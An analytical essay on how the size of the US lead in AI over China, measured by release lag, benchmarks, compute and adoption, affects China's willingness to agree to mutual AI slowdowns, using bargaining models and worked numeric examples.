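# How a leading AI power's lead affects a trailing power's willingness to agree to slowdowns

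## What is a lead in AI, and what would a slowdown ask of the state behind?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in the United States and China, and the United States is ahead. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from an American developer, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba are some months behind. Some researchers, campaigners and AI executives want the whole field to move more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The two governments held their first formal talks on the risks of AI in 2024 and returned to the subject in 2026.

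A slowdown, meaning any agreed limit on how fast AI capabilities advance, would hold back both China and the United States, the country China is trying to catch. China might therefore have a reason to want one, and that reason might grow as China falls further behind. But the reason might also stop growing at some point, or a state far behind might come to see a slowdown as a way of keeping it there. The question is how a larger lead affects the willingness of the trailing state (the one whose best AI is behind) to agree to a slowdown.

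Neither "lead" nor "slowdown" has a single meaning, and the answer depends a good deal on which meaning one picks.

### Four measures of a lead

The most common measure of a lead in AI is time. An evaluator tests a Chinese model, finds the American model of about the same ability, and counts the months between their release dates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, does this with a method from school testing, treating models as students and the tasks in a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Fitting this formula to all the results gives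 each model one ability score. Using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

The measured lag depends on the model and the subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model, released in June 2026, to an American model from December 2025 overall and to one from February 2026 on hacking tasks, which are lags of about six and four months. Epoch AI estimates that the gap between the two countries has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The newest estimate is second-hand, from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which reported at the end of November 2026 that Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article also suggested that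 the gap could reach nine months. Six to nine months seems a fair working figure for late 2026.

These counts run from release dates, so they miss any model a company has built but not yet released. People discussing the lead often cite a smaller figure by mistake. Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. That figure compares ways of releasing a model rather than countries, since American firms publish open-weight models too and some Chinese models are closed.

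One can instead measure the lead as a **benchmark gap**, by comparing scores directly. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate, dated 5 October, that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 3% on the LiveBench benchmark (81.1 points against 83.4), down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Less than eight weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index of 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one, a gap of 28%. The two results differ partly because of new American releases and a change in how Artificial Analysis computes its index, and partly because the two scales test different things.

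Percentage gaps also shrink on easy tests, because good models all approach full marks. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Developers cannot prepare for PortBench because it is unpublished. Many of them buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, as Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes, and this is not limited to Chinese developers. The choice of test can change the measured gap by half a year. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but CAISI measured a gap of eight months.

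A gap in points can be converted into months if the frontier moves at a steady rate. Epoch AI reports that the frontier on its composite index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Two models from December 2025, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 152.0 and 144.6. Dividing the 7.4-point difference by 14 gives a little over six months, which agrees with the direct count. But the uncertainty range around each score is six to eight points wide, about as wide as the gap, so a reported change of a month or two in the lead may be noise.

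**Computing power.** AI developers need very large numbers of specialised chips to train and run models, and the American advantage here is much bigger. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter export controls, but other estimates also show a large American lead. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts total American computing power at ten times China's. It also reports a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if no chips were smuggled, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Smuggling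 makes such a large difference that the output of Chinese factories is a poor measure of the chips Chinese labs actually use.

Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, yet Chinese models are only six to nine months behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* attributes the smaller gap to the advantages of following closely. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt methods that American labs have already proven, and rent or smuggle American chips. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. The larger figure falls within the range implied by the chip comparison, so the explanation reconciles the two measures, though it rests on one author's estimate.

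**Use in the economy and the armed forces.** A model matters to a state's power only once factories, ministries and armies use it. There is no agreed measure of this adoption. Astral Codex Ten considers China most likely to lead here because of its strength in manufacturing, and describes a Chinese strategy of tolerating somewhat weaker models while putting them into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. Anthropic concedes that faster adoption could outweigh having weaker models, and reports that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Lower prices also help adoption. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

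The measures can give different results in the same month, and all of them can be true. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the eight-month lead might have collapsed. The model ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by September. The British and American testing institutes had meanwhile examined its hacking ability, and The Decoder reported their finding under the title *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

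Some writers doubt that a lead is a useful idea in AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by two law professors (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), argues that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too fast for anyone to stay ahead. For example, DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model four months after OpenAI's o1 had shown that such models work. The paper allows for exceptions, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on industrial capacity. An AI lead seems to be partly of each kind, since rivals can easily catch up on models but not on chips.

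A trailing state's behaviour ultimately depends on the recognised lead, the one its own leaders believe exists and matters. The 3% figure reached Chinese readers within days through *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily that called the gap the lowest on record. An official who relies on that figure will think the race is nearly even, but a colleague who counts chips will not.

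### Three kinds of slowdown

An agreement could take at least three forms:

- A **freeze in place** stops both sides where they stand.
- A **common ceiling** sets one capability limit for both and lets the trailing state catch up to it.
- A **shared limit on pace** lets both continue, but more slowly.

Suppose the United States leads by six months and both countries would advance at the same speed without a slowdown. One unit of progress is what either country achieves in a month at that speed, so the gap starts at six units. The table shows where they stand a year after they sign an agreement.

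| Arrangement | US progress in 12 months | Chinese progress in 12 months | Gap after 12 months | When China reaches the starting US level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 12 | 12 | 6 | After 6 months |
| Freeze in place | 0 | 0 | 6 | Not while the freeze lasts |
| Common ceiling at the starting US level | 0 | 6 | 0 | After 6 months |
| Common ceiling 6 units higher | 6 | 12 | 0 | After 6 months |
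| Both at half speed | 6 | 6 | 6 | After 12 months |

A freeze requires the most from China, which must give up catching up. Under a common ceiling, China gives up only overtaking, while the United States sacrifices more because it loses its lead. A limit on pace leaves the gap in capability unchanged but doubles the time China needs to reach the current American level. It also shows that a lead measured in months can grow while the capability gap stays the same. At half speed the gap stays at six units, but an evaluator who counts the months between release dates would see the lead grow from six months to twelve over the first year. Under a freeze the same count would rise by a month every month, reaching 18 after a year, even though neither side had built anything.

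The assumption that China would keep its normal speed under a ceiling is doubtful, because some of that speed depends on the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters for planning a slowdown is the one that would exist once the slowdown was under way. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. If a ceiling came with tighter protection of American models, China could take well over six months to reach it. If the existing American models stayed open to study, six months might be about right.

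None of the three forms, as defined here, restricts the other measures of a lead. Under a freeze on capabilities, the United States would keep its chips and could use them to pull away quickly if the agreement broke down. China could keep putting existing models into factories and weapons, and might gain ground that way. Holding back a finished model for testing doesn't count as a slowdown, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. ChinaTalk argues that such delays could even widen the true gap, since Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from.

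### Wanting a slowdown, accepting one and getting one

Astral Codex Ten quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which expects that a well-enforced treaty to halt AI development is something China "will want to see as well". That may be true, but the sentence combines three things that need not go together.

China's motive, its acceptance of a deal and agreement between the two states are separate things. China may want the United States slowed, but it may or may not accept a particular text, which would bind China too. Agreement also requires an American signature. All three can be compared using each state's no-deal value, which is what it expects to get if the race continues. A state's gain from a deal is the value of the deal minus its no-deal value, and it has reason to accept only if that gain is positive.

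Suppose, using invented numbers, that China values the continuing race at 40, a freeze at 35, a common ceiling at 55, and a slowdown that bound only the United States at 80. China would have a strong motive to see the United States slowed, but it would still refuse the freeze, which is worth 5 less to it than the race, and accept the ceiling, which is worth 15 more. If the United States values the race at 70, the freeze at 75 and the ceiling at 60, it would accept the freeze and refuse the ceiling, so the two sides would have no agreement they could both sign. Even when both would gain from an agreement, they need verification, the means by which each checks that the other is keeping its word, and each must believe that the other will not exploit a stronger position later.

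"Willingness" here means how ready the trailing state is to sign an agreement that binds it as well as the leader. A state may be willing even if no treaty exists, and its diplomats may praise restraint even if it would reject a given limit. There are three possible answers to how willingness changes with the lead.

- **It rises.** The further behind a state is, the worse it expects to do if the race goes on, and so the more it gains from any limit on the leader.
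- **It levels off.** Once the trailing state's leaders recognise that they are behind, further months of lead add little or nothing to their motive, a point known here as saturation.
- **It falls.** The larger the lead, the worse the second place in which a slowdown would fix the trailing state, until racing on looks better than signing.

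## Why would a trailing state gain from slowing the leader?

A trailing state may become more willing to agree to a slowdown as the leader's advantage grows. A state that is behind expects to lose the race and to be badly harmed by losing. It therefore has little to gain from racing on, so even a modest agreement may look better.

### The value of having no deal

The idea of a no-deal value comes from bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who could cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. He set the value of "the anticipation of no cooperation between the bargainers" at zero for both and measured every possible deal from that baseline. In his example, Bill and Jack swap belongings. Bill gives up items worth 8 to him and receives items worth 20, so he gains 12, while Jack gains 5. A state's gain from a deal is likewise how much better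 off it is than it would be without one.

Nash's bargainers cannot affect each other without consent, so if their talks fail, each keeps his own things. A state that refuses a deal, however, can still harm its rival. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) analyzes this kind of bargaining. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can instead start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, so neither should accept less than $30.

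Now suppose one state's chance of winning drops to 30%. War is then worth only $10 to it, so it should take any offer above that, including many it would have refused before. This is a simple version of the incentive argument. But the other state now has a 70% chance of winning and should refuse anything below $50. The range of splits both would accept shifts in the stronger state's favour but stays $40 wide. If the two share the gain equally, as Nash's solution requires when the bargainers deal in money, the weaker state gets $30, compared with $50 at equal strength. So falling behind makes a state more willing to sign, but it also worsens the terms it can expect, and it doesn't by itself make a treaty more likely.

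### A worked example

The same reasoning can be applied to AI with a small model. Let L be the lead in months, and let "arriving first" mean being the first to build AI that gives a decisive advantage, a capability that would let its holder impose its will on rivals. The trailing state's no-deal value is

N(L) = (1 − x) · [q(L) · W + (1 − q(L)) · S] + x · D

and its gain from a deal is

G(L) = A − N(L).

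| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| q(L) | The trailing state's chance of still arriving first | 0.5 · e^(−L/6) |
| W | Value of arriving first | 100 |
| S | Value of arriving second | 10 |
| x | Probability that the race ends in a disaster for both states | 0.2 |
| D | Value of that disaster | 0 |
| A | Value of the agreement | 50 |

These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for China or the United States. The scale runs from disaster at 0 to first place at 100, and one can read the values in between as gambles between those two outcomes, which is how Nash treats preferences. Setting S at 10 assumes a very grim view of second place, since the state would be indifferent between certain second place and a gamble with a 10% chance of first place and a 90% chance of disaster. Setting A at 50 means that the state values the agreement as much as a coin toss between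 first place and disaster.

The term in square brackets is the value of a race that does not end in disaster. At parity the state has an even chance of arriving first, so that value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. There is a 20% chance of a disaster, which is worth 0, so the value of having no deal is 0.8 × 55 = 44. The agreement is worth 50, so the state gains 6 by signing, but slightly worse terms would eliminate that gain.

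When the state is six months behind, its chance of arriving first is 0.5 × e^(−1), or about 18%. A race without disaster is worth 26.6, the no-deal value is 21.2, and the gain from an agreement is 28.8. The agreement is worth the same as it was at parity, but the state gains almost five times as much from it because having no deal is now much worse.

The gain depends heavily on how quickly a state's chance of arriving first falls as it drops further behind. If a state six months behind still had a 40% chance, its gain would be only 13.2. The state's decision depends on its own leaders' estimate of that chance, just as it depends on their estimate of the lead. Fearon notes that if both sides in his example are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. Similarly, a government that expects to overtake the leader has little reason to sign a slowdown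 agreement.

The argument also assumes that coming second is much worse than coming first. If S, the value of coming second, is 70 instead of 10, a six-month lead adds only 7.6 to the trailing state's gain, rather than 22.8. S might be that high if the country that arrives second soon gets most of the benefits. Arbel and Tokson claim that AI knowledge leaks too fast for anyone to stay ahead. If they are right, S would be higher, which would weaken the trailing state's incentive to slow the leader.

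### What shared danger adds

A state may also want a slowdown because it fears the technology itself. The model represents this fear with x, the chance of a disaster that harms both sides. Only x varies in the table.

| Chance of shared disaster | Gain at parity | Gain when six months behind | Amount added by the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5 | 23.4 | 28.4 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| 20% | 6 | 28.8 | 22.8 |
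| 40% | 17 | 34.1 | 17.1 |

If there were no chance of disaster, a state six months behind would sign the agreement only because it was losing, and a state at parity would refuse. At parity, signing becomes worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes about 9%, and at 40% the gain is 17. A government may therefore ask for a slowdown even if it is not behind.

A trailing government that mainly fears the technology would probably accept limits on itself and still want them after it has caught up. One that mainly fears losing would probably prefer limits on the leader alone and lose interest as the gap closes.

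Greater danger also makes the lead less important, because who arrives first matters in fewer outcomes. On these numbers, greater danger affects the trailing state less than a state at parity, because a state that expects to come second has less to lose. This difference would matter less if the trailing state's leaders thought disaster far worse than second place. With D at −100 and the chance of disaster still at 20%, the gain at parity rises from 6 to 26.

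The table keeps the agreement's value at 50 throughout, but a real agreement would leave some danger in place. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, simulated how much danger a pause might remove, using inputs taken from a scenario rather than measured. If the danger ends once the first country finishes developing its most advanced AI, the chance of catastrophe is 80% when both countries race, 27% with a 12-month mutual pause, and 7% with a 24-month pause. But the value of a pause depends heavily on what each side does after it. If the second country carries on and runs its own risks, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79%.

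Gan's paper also contains a bargaining model with the same structure as the one above, in which refusing the agreement leads to the race. In its worked example, survival is worth 1 to each country and control of the technology is worth another 4, split equally, so each country gets 3 if it avoids catastrophe. Racing carries a 40% chance of catastrophe and costs 0.8, so it is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. A mutual pause carries a 10% chance and costs 0.2, so it is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. The gain of 1.5 consists of 0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from savings on development, and none of it comes from being behind. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the example shows only that such a gain is possible.

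A state that gains more from an agreement can also accept more verification. In Gan's example, a country that secretly advances while its rival pauses gets 3.2, compared with 2.5 for complying, so the agreement needs inspections. Each country will accept the burden of those inspections only up to the amount it gains from the deal.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that danger alone can make restraint worthwhile. Their preprint models a frontrunner and a laggard competing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every economically relevant field. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which would harm both states. Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything and there is little technical uncertainty. Under the paper's formulas,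 if one state pauses, the other should prefer to pause too when it believes that losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. For a state to prefer pausing while its rival races, that figure would have to be at least about 8.9.

The authors believe that perceived danger is rising, but most of their evidence comes from polls of Americans, statements by Western researchers and executives, and steps taken by the American and British governments. This evidence is more relevant to the leading state than to the trailing one.

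In this model, the further behind a trailing state is, the more harmful losing control must be before it would match a pause by the leader. The threshold rises from 1.6 towards 4.2 as the gap widens. This does not contradict the incentive argument, because the two make different comparisons. The incentive argument compares a deal with a race between both states, while the threshold compares pausing with racing against a leader that has stopped. A state far behind has little prospect of winning if both pause, so it has the most to gain from racing while the leader is stopped. It might therefore be keen to sign an agreement and also to cheat on it.

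In both models, though, the trailing state gains less from a deal when it is further behind. Gan's agreement preserves each country's share of control, and if the follower's share is 40% instead of 50%, its gain from the deal falls from 1.5 to 1.38. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard's gain from a mutual pause over a mutual race also shrinks slightly as it falls further behind. In both cases, a larger lead lowers the value of the race to the trailing state, but it lowers the value of the deal by more, because the deal keeps that state behind.

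The worked example avoids this problem by keeping A at 50 regardless of the size of the lead. That is reasonable for a common ceiling, because the trailing state ends up level with the leader however far behind it started. It is much less reasonable for a freeze in place, which preserves the gap between them.

### Who makes the argument

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if the United States and China were neck and neck there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pressing on, because the economic and military value of AI would make that the rational choice for each. In the worked example, this means a gain of zero or less at parity, which occurs only if both governments put the chance of disaster below about 9%. That fits Amodei's view that the arguments about catastrophic risk, though they worried him, were nowhere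 near strong enough to make two competing superpowers pause, and that only "truly compelling evidence" of danger might do so.

Amodei's remedy was for the United States to have a lead of about two years, created partly by export controls, so that it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. The leader would then be slowing down alone, without needing China's agreement. The interview therefore supports the claim that parity discourages restraint better than it supports the claim that a trailing state will agree to restraint. Amodei came closer to the second claim when he said the world would eventually need some international governance of AI, and that he hoped the United States could negotiate it "from a place of strength".

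Anthropic made the connection more directly in its *2028* paper, which describes the prospects for productive engagement with China as "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". In the paper's favourable scenario, the United States leads by 12 to 24 months, which gives it leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and other issues. In the unfavourable scenario, the two countries are nearly level, which Anthropic expects would push companies in both to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.

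The paper doesn't explain what limits China would accept or why leverage would lead it to agree to them. The engagement it supports is mainly dialogue about shared risks, which would require far less of China than a slowdown.

Someone who works on export control policy made the argument most plainly in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose members often write about AI risk. They were replying to alesziegler, who had defended the partial lifting of American controls on chip sales to China. In alesziegler's view, the world needs an immediate international pause if superintelligence might be close, and hostile measures destroy the trust that a pause would require. The reply was that a pause needs leverage first. China would agree only if the alternative was a race it was losing, and if the United States gave up its advantage in chips before any deal, China would be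 well placed to race and have no reason to sign. In the model's terms, chip controls lower China's no-deal value by reducing its chance of arriving first.

The response was that a deal needs trust as well as leverage, that the United States already has plenty of leverage, and that the Biden administration had no plan for a joint pause when it imposed the controls. Both sides could be right. Controls may make racing less valuable to China, but they may also make an agreement less valuable if they convince Beijing that Washington would break its word. In the worked example, falling from parity to six months behind reduces the no-deal value by 22.8, so distrust would have to reduce the agreement's value of 50 by nearly half to cancel that out. Nobody has measured either effect for the real controls, so the example can't show which is larger.

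In a later post, alesziegler raised a different objection, that China is unlikely to accept a "subordinate position" in AI at all. On this view, China would agree only to a slowdown that set the same ceiling for both countries. A wider American lead would then make a deal harder to reach, since the United States would have more to give up.

Most people who expect leverage to help would want an American lead even if no agreement were possible. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he did not think authoritarian countries would use powerful AI well. Anthropic's paper focuses mainly on automated repression, the military balance and who sets the rules for AI. Another defender of chip controls in the forum debate thought a negotiated pause much less likely than other outcomes, and valued the controls mainly because they might give American developers more time for safety work. Their support for a lead is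 therefore weak evidence that they expect it to bring China to an agreement.

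## Does that motive stop growing once the lead is recognised?

In the worked example, a state at parity gains 6 by choosing an agreement over the race, and a state six months behind gains 28.8. There are three reasons to doubt that the gain keeps rising like this, which would let the United States draw ever larger concessions from China simply by pulling further ahead. China's chance of catching up may already be so small that a longer lead barely lowers it. Its leaders may respond to learning that they are behind, and much less to the exact distance. And once they want an agreement, distrust or the terms on offer may still hold them back, and a longer lead does not fix either problem.

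### When catching up is already unlikely

A longer lead lowers the trailing state's no-deal value by lowering its chance of arriving first, and that chance cannot fall below zero. With the same illustrative values as before, the formula for the gain simplifies to

G(L) = 42 − 36 · e^(−L/6).

The agreement's value stays at 50 throughout, as it might under a common ceiling.

| Lead in months | Chance of arriving first | No-deal value | Gain from the deal |
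|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 44 | 6 |
| 6 | 18% | 21.2 | 28.8 |
| 12 | 7% | 12.9 | 37.1 |
| 24 | 1% | 8.7 | 41.3 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 8 | 42 |

The first six months of lead add 22.8 to the gain, while extending the lead from 12 to 24 months adds only 4.2. The gain can never exceed 42, because even a state that is certain to come second has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster and values second place at 10, so having no deal is still worth 8 to it.

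How soon the curve flattens depends on how quickly the chance of overtaking fades as the lead grows. If it faded half as fast, the gain would reach 37.1 at a lead of 24 months instead of 12. Nobody has measured that rate for AI, so the example gives a reason to expect the gain to level off at some point but doesn't show how large the lead would be when it does.

The gain limits the concessions a state will make as well as the inspections it will accept. Suppose opening its data centres to inspectors would mean a loss of 20 for the state. It would refuse at parity and accept once it was about three months behind. It would accept a package with a loss of 40 only at about 17 months behind, and it would never accept one with a loss of 45. Doubling a 12-month lead therefore raises the loss the state will accept by at most 4.2. That might settle a negotiation stuck on a small difference, but it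 wouldn't produce a much more demanding treaty.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard's threshold for matching a pause also levels off as the gap grows. When technical uncertainty is low, a gap of 0.2 on their scale already raises the threshold to about 3.6, close to its limit of 4.2. But this threshold reflects the temptation to race during the leader's pause rather than the wish for a deal.

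*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, comes closer to modelling willingness. In its model, two states decide in each period whether to do research, and the state that is ahead can share some of its discoveries. Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops pursuing transformative AI, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The further behind the laggard is, the more it gains from cooperating. In one example, it refuses the deal when it is one discovery behind and accepts when it is two behind. The deal restrains only the laggard, so it isn't a mutual slowdown.

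In that model the loser suffers the same penalty however far behind it finishes, so as the trailing power's chance of winning approaches zero, the fear of losing can add very little more to its motive. The motive also levels off in the worked example, because second place there is always worth 10.

### If falling further behind keeps getting worse

*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) gives reasons to think the trailing power's motive to agree to a slowdown stops growing once the lead is large, and reasons to think it keeps growing, since second place might be worse when the winner is further ahead. The paper compares the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner whose rival starts 9.5 miles ahead has almost no hope, and moving the rival up another tenth of a mile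 would hardly change that. The runner would give up almost anything to cancel the race in either case, so the longer lead adds little to the motive.

But they also explain why, unlike in a footrace, the gains from an AI lead may grow faster than the lead itself. If having an AI 5% better than a rival's brings a country roughly an extra 5% of world output, having one 10% better might bring 20%. They call this "momentum" and expect it if AI speeds up growth and countries reinvest the proceeds in better AI. They use this to argue that two countries running neck and neck gain little from racing. The same reasoning implies that a trailing state loses more with each step it falls behind.

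The example can include this if the value of second place falls by one point for each month of lead, so that S = 10 − L.

| Lead in months | Gain if S stays at 10 | Gain if S = 10 − L | Gain if S = 10 − L but never falls below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 28.8 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| 12 | 37.1 | 46.1 | 44.6 |
| 24 | 41.3 | 60.4 | 49.3 |
| Ceiling | 42 | None | 50 |

With S = 10 − L, the trailing state's gain keeps growing as the lead grows. Even when the state has almost no chance of arriving first, each further month of lead adds about 0.8. Goldstein and Salib's figures suggest a steeper relationship, since doubling the advantage quadruples the reward. If S falls with the square of the lead and reaches the same value at 12 months, the gain rises from 46.1 at 12 months to 79.4 at 24.

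After ten months, however, S is below zero, which is the value of a disaster that harms both states. Leaders with those preferences would rather see the disaster than come second for certain. A government that expected to lose power might feel that way, but this is a strong assumption. The last column drops it. If second place is never worse than disaster, the ceiling returns, at 50 instead of 42. The ceiling would be higher for leaders who value disaster far below 0, because second place could lose more value before it was as bad as disaster.

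Whether the motive stops growing depends mainly on what the leader could do with a longer lead. If AI gives its holder a decisive advantage, the trailing state loses once the leader gets there, and a leader arriving two years early is little worse for it than one arriving a year early. If the benefits instead accumulate, as a growing share of world output or a widening military margin, each extra month of lead adds to the trailing state's loss. The speed of progress also matters, because a month of lead will represent a bigger difference in capability than it does now if AI begins to accelerate its own development. Rapid leaks of knowledge, of the kind Arbel and Tokson describe, would make that difference smaller.

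The motive could also jump late. Suppose second place is worth 40 while the leader's margin is too small to be decisive, and drops to 10 once the lead passes 18 months. The gain would be −6 at parity, 9.2 at six months, 14.8 at 12 and 41.3 at 24. The second year of lead would then add more than the first, and anyone who looked only at leads of up to a year would wrongly conclude that the motive had nearly stopped growing. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, and its case for leverage is much stronger if something important changes within that range. There is currently no agreed measure of how much each extra month harms the trailing country, so choosing between these shapes is a matter of judgement. I think there is probably a ceiling, but only because harm cannot grow without limit, and it could lie well beyond any lead seen so far.

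### What the trailing state's leaders believe

An American lead of 12 months gives China no extra reason to sign if its leaders think the two countries are level.

Suppose the trailing power's leaders see a 20% chance that they are 12 months behind and an 80% chance that they are level. Their expected gain is 0.2 × 37.1 + 0.8 × 6 = 12.2. If new evidence raises the 20% to 90%, the gain rises to 34.0, although the lead has not changed. If they kept the probability at 20% and the possible lead doubled to 24 months, the gain would rise by less than 1. Their willingness would therefore jump when they accepted that they were behind. Once they were sure they were 12 months behind, a larger gap could add at most 4.9 to the gain.

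A rival may see only part of the lead because some models are unreleased. If China sees six months of a 12-month lead, its gain is 28.8 rather than 37.1. Suspecting that the lead is larger can make up some of the difference. When the visible gap is already 12 months, suspecting that it is really 24 barely changes the motive, so hidden models matter most when the visible gap is small.

Observers disagreed about whether DeepSeek's R1 had closed the gap between China and the US. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", and many Americans took R1 as proof that China had caught up. Goldstein and Salib were not convinced. R1 matched OpenAI's o1, but OpenAI had announced its stronger o3 model a few weeks earlier, which would leave DeepSeek a full generation behind. OpenAI also claimed, without publishing evidence, that DeepSeek had distilled one of its models.

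Officials in the same government may also disagree. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders understand uncertainty differently. The decision on the treaty depends on the beliefs of whoever makes it.

A state's chance of arriving first depends on where it expects to be later as well as where it is now. A government that is 12 months behind but expects to be only three months behind by the time it matters gains 20.2 from the agreement instead of 37.1. Good news about catching up can therefore weaken the motive before the gap has narrowed.

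Recognising a lead changes a trailing state's willingness only if its leaders also expect the lead to hurt them. They may accept that they are months behind but deny that it matters, perhaps because they expect to win by putting AI into factories and weapons sooner. In the example, that means a high value for second place (S). If S is 70, the gain from agreeing is −18 at parity and never rises above −6, so the state would refuse this agreement however far behind it fell.

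### What models of information in races show

Economists and political scientists have modelled how rivals behave when they learn how far apart they are. Most of this work is about how much risk the rivals take, and is only indirectly relevant to their willingness to agree to a slowdown.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state starts with a capability x, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is k = x − s. State 1 wins with probability

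e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where m measures how decisive a small advantage in performance is. The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. Winning is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and losing to a rival whose technology works is worth 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them.

The paper compares three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both know both. Publishing the capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners is unlikely to change the result. States that discover they are close cut corners drastically. On balance, public knowledge makes the race safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. In one set of simulations, private knowledge became safer when decisiveness (m) reached 6. *Safety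 Not Guaranteed* reports a related result that a laggard with low capability does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

In this work, the trailing state cuts fewer corners when the lead is large and recognised. But Emery-Xu and colleagues did not let the states make agreements, which they suggest as a subject for later research. A state that stops cutting corners because it cannot win does not thereby become willing to sign an agreement.

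Their formulas do, however, give a reason to doubt the incentive argument. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins and both states know the gap, a race at parity is certain to end in disaster, which is worth 0 to each. As the gap grows, the leader can take more safety precautions, so the race becomes safer and the laggard's expected payoff without a deal rises until it levels off at 1 − η. The worked example rules this out by fixing the chance of disaster at 20%. If an even race carried an 80% chance of disaster and a 12-month lead cut that to 20%, the gain from an agreement would be 39 at parity and 37.1 at 12 months, so the lead would slightly weaken the motive.

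Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with two episodes from October 1957. In the first, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building faster, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The researchers suggest that proof of a large Soviet lead might have discouraged the Americans, whereas an unproven boast did not. In the second, the Soviet Union publicly proved its ability by launching the satellite Sputnik, and the United States sped up again. The researchers attribute this to a small gap, since the first American satellite followed within four months. Both explanations fit the model, but the researchers chose them after the event, and the cases involve the same two countries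 at the same time. The episodes do show that a government that believes it is behind can respond by racing harder.

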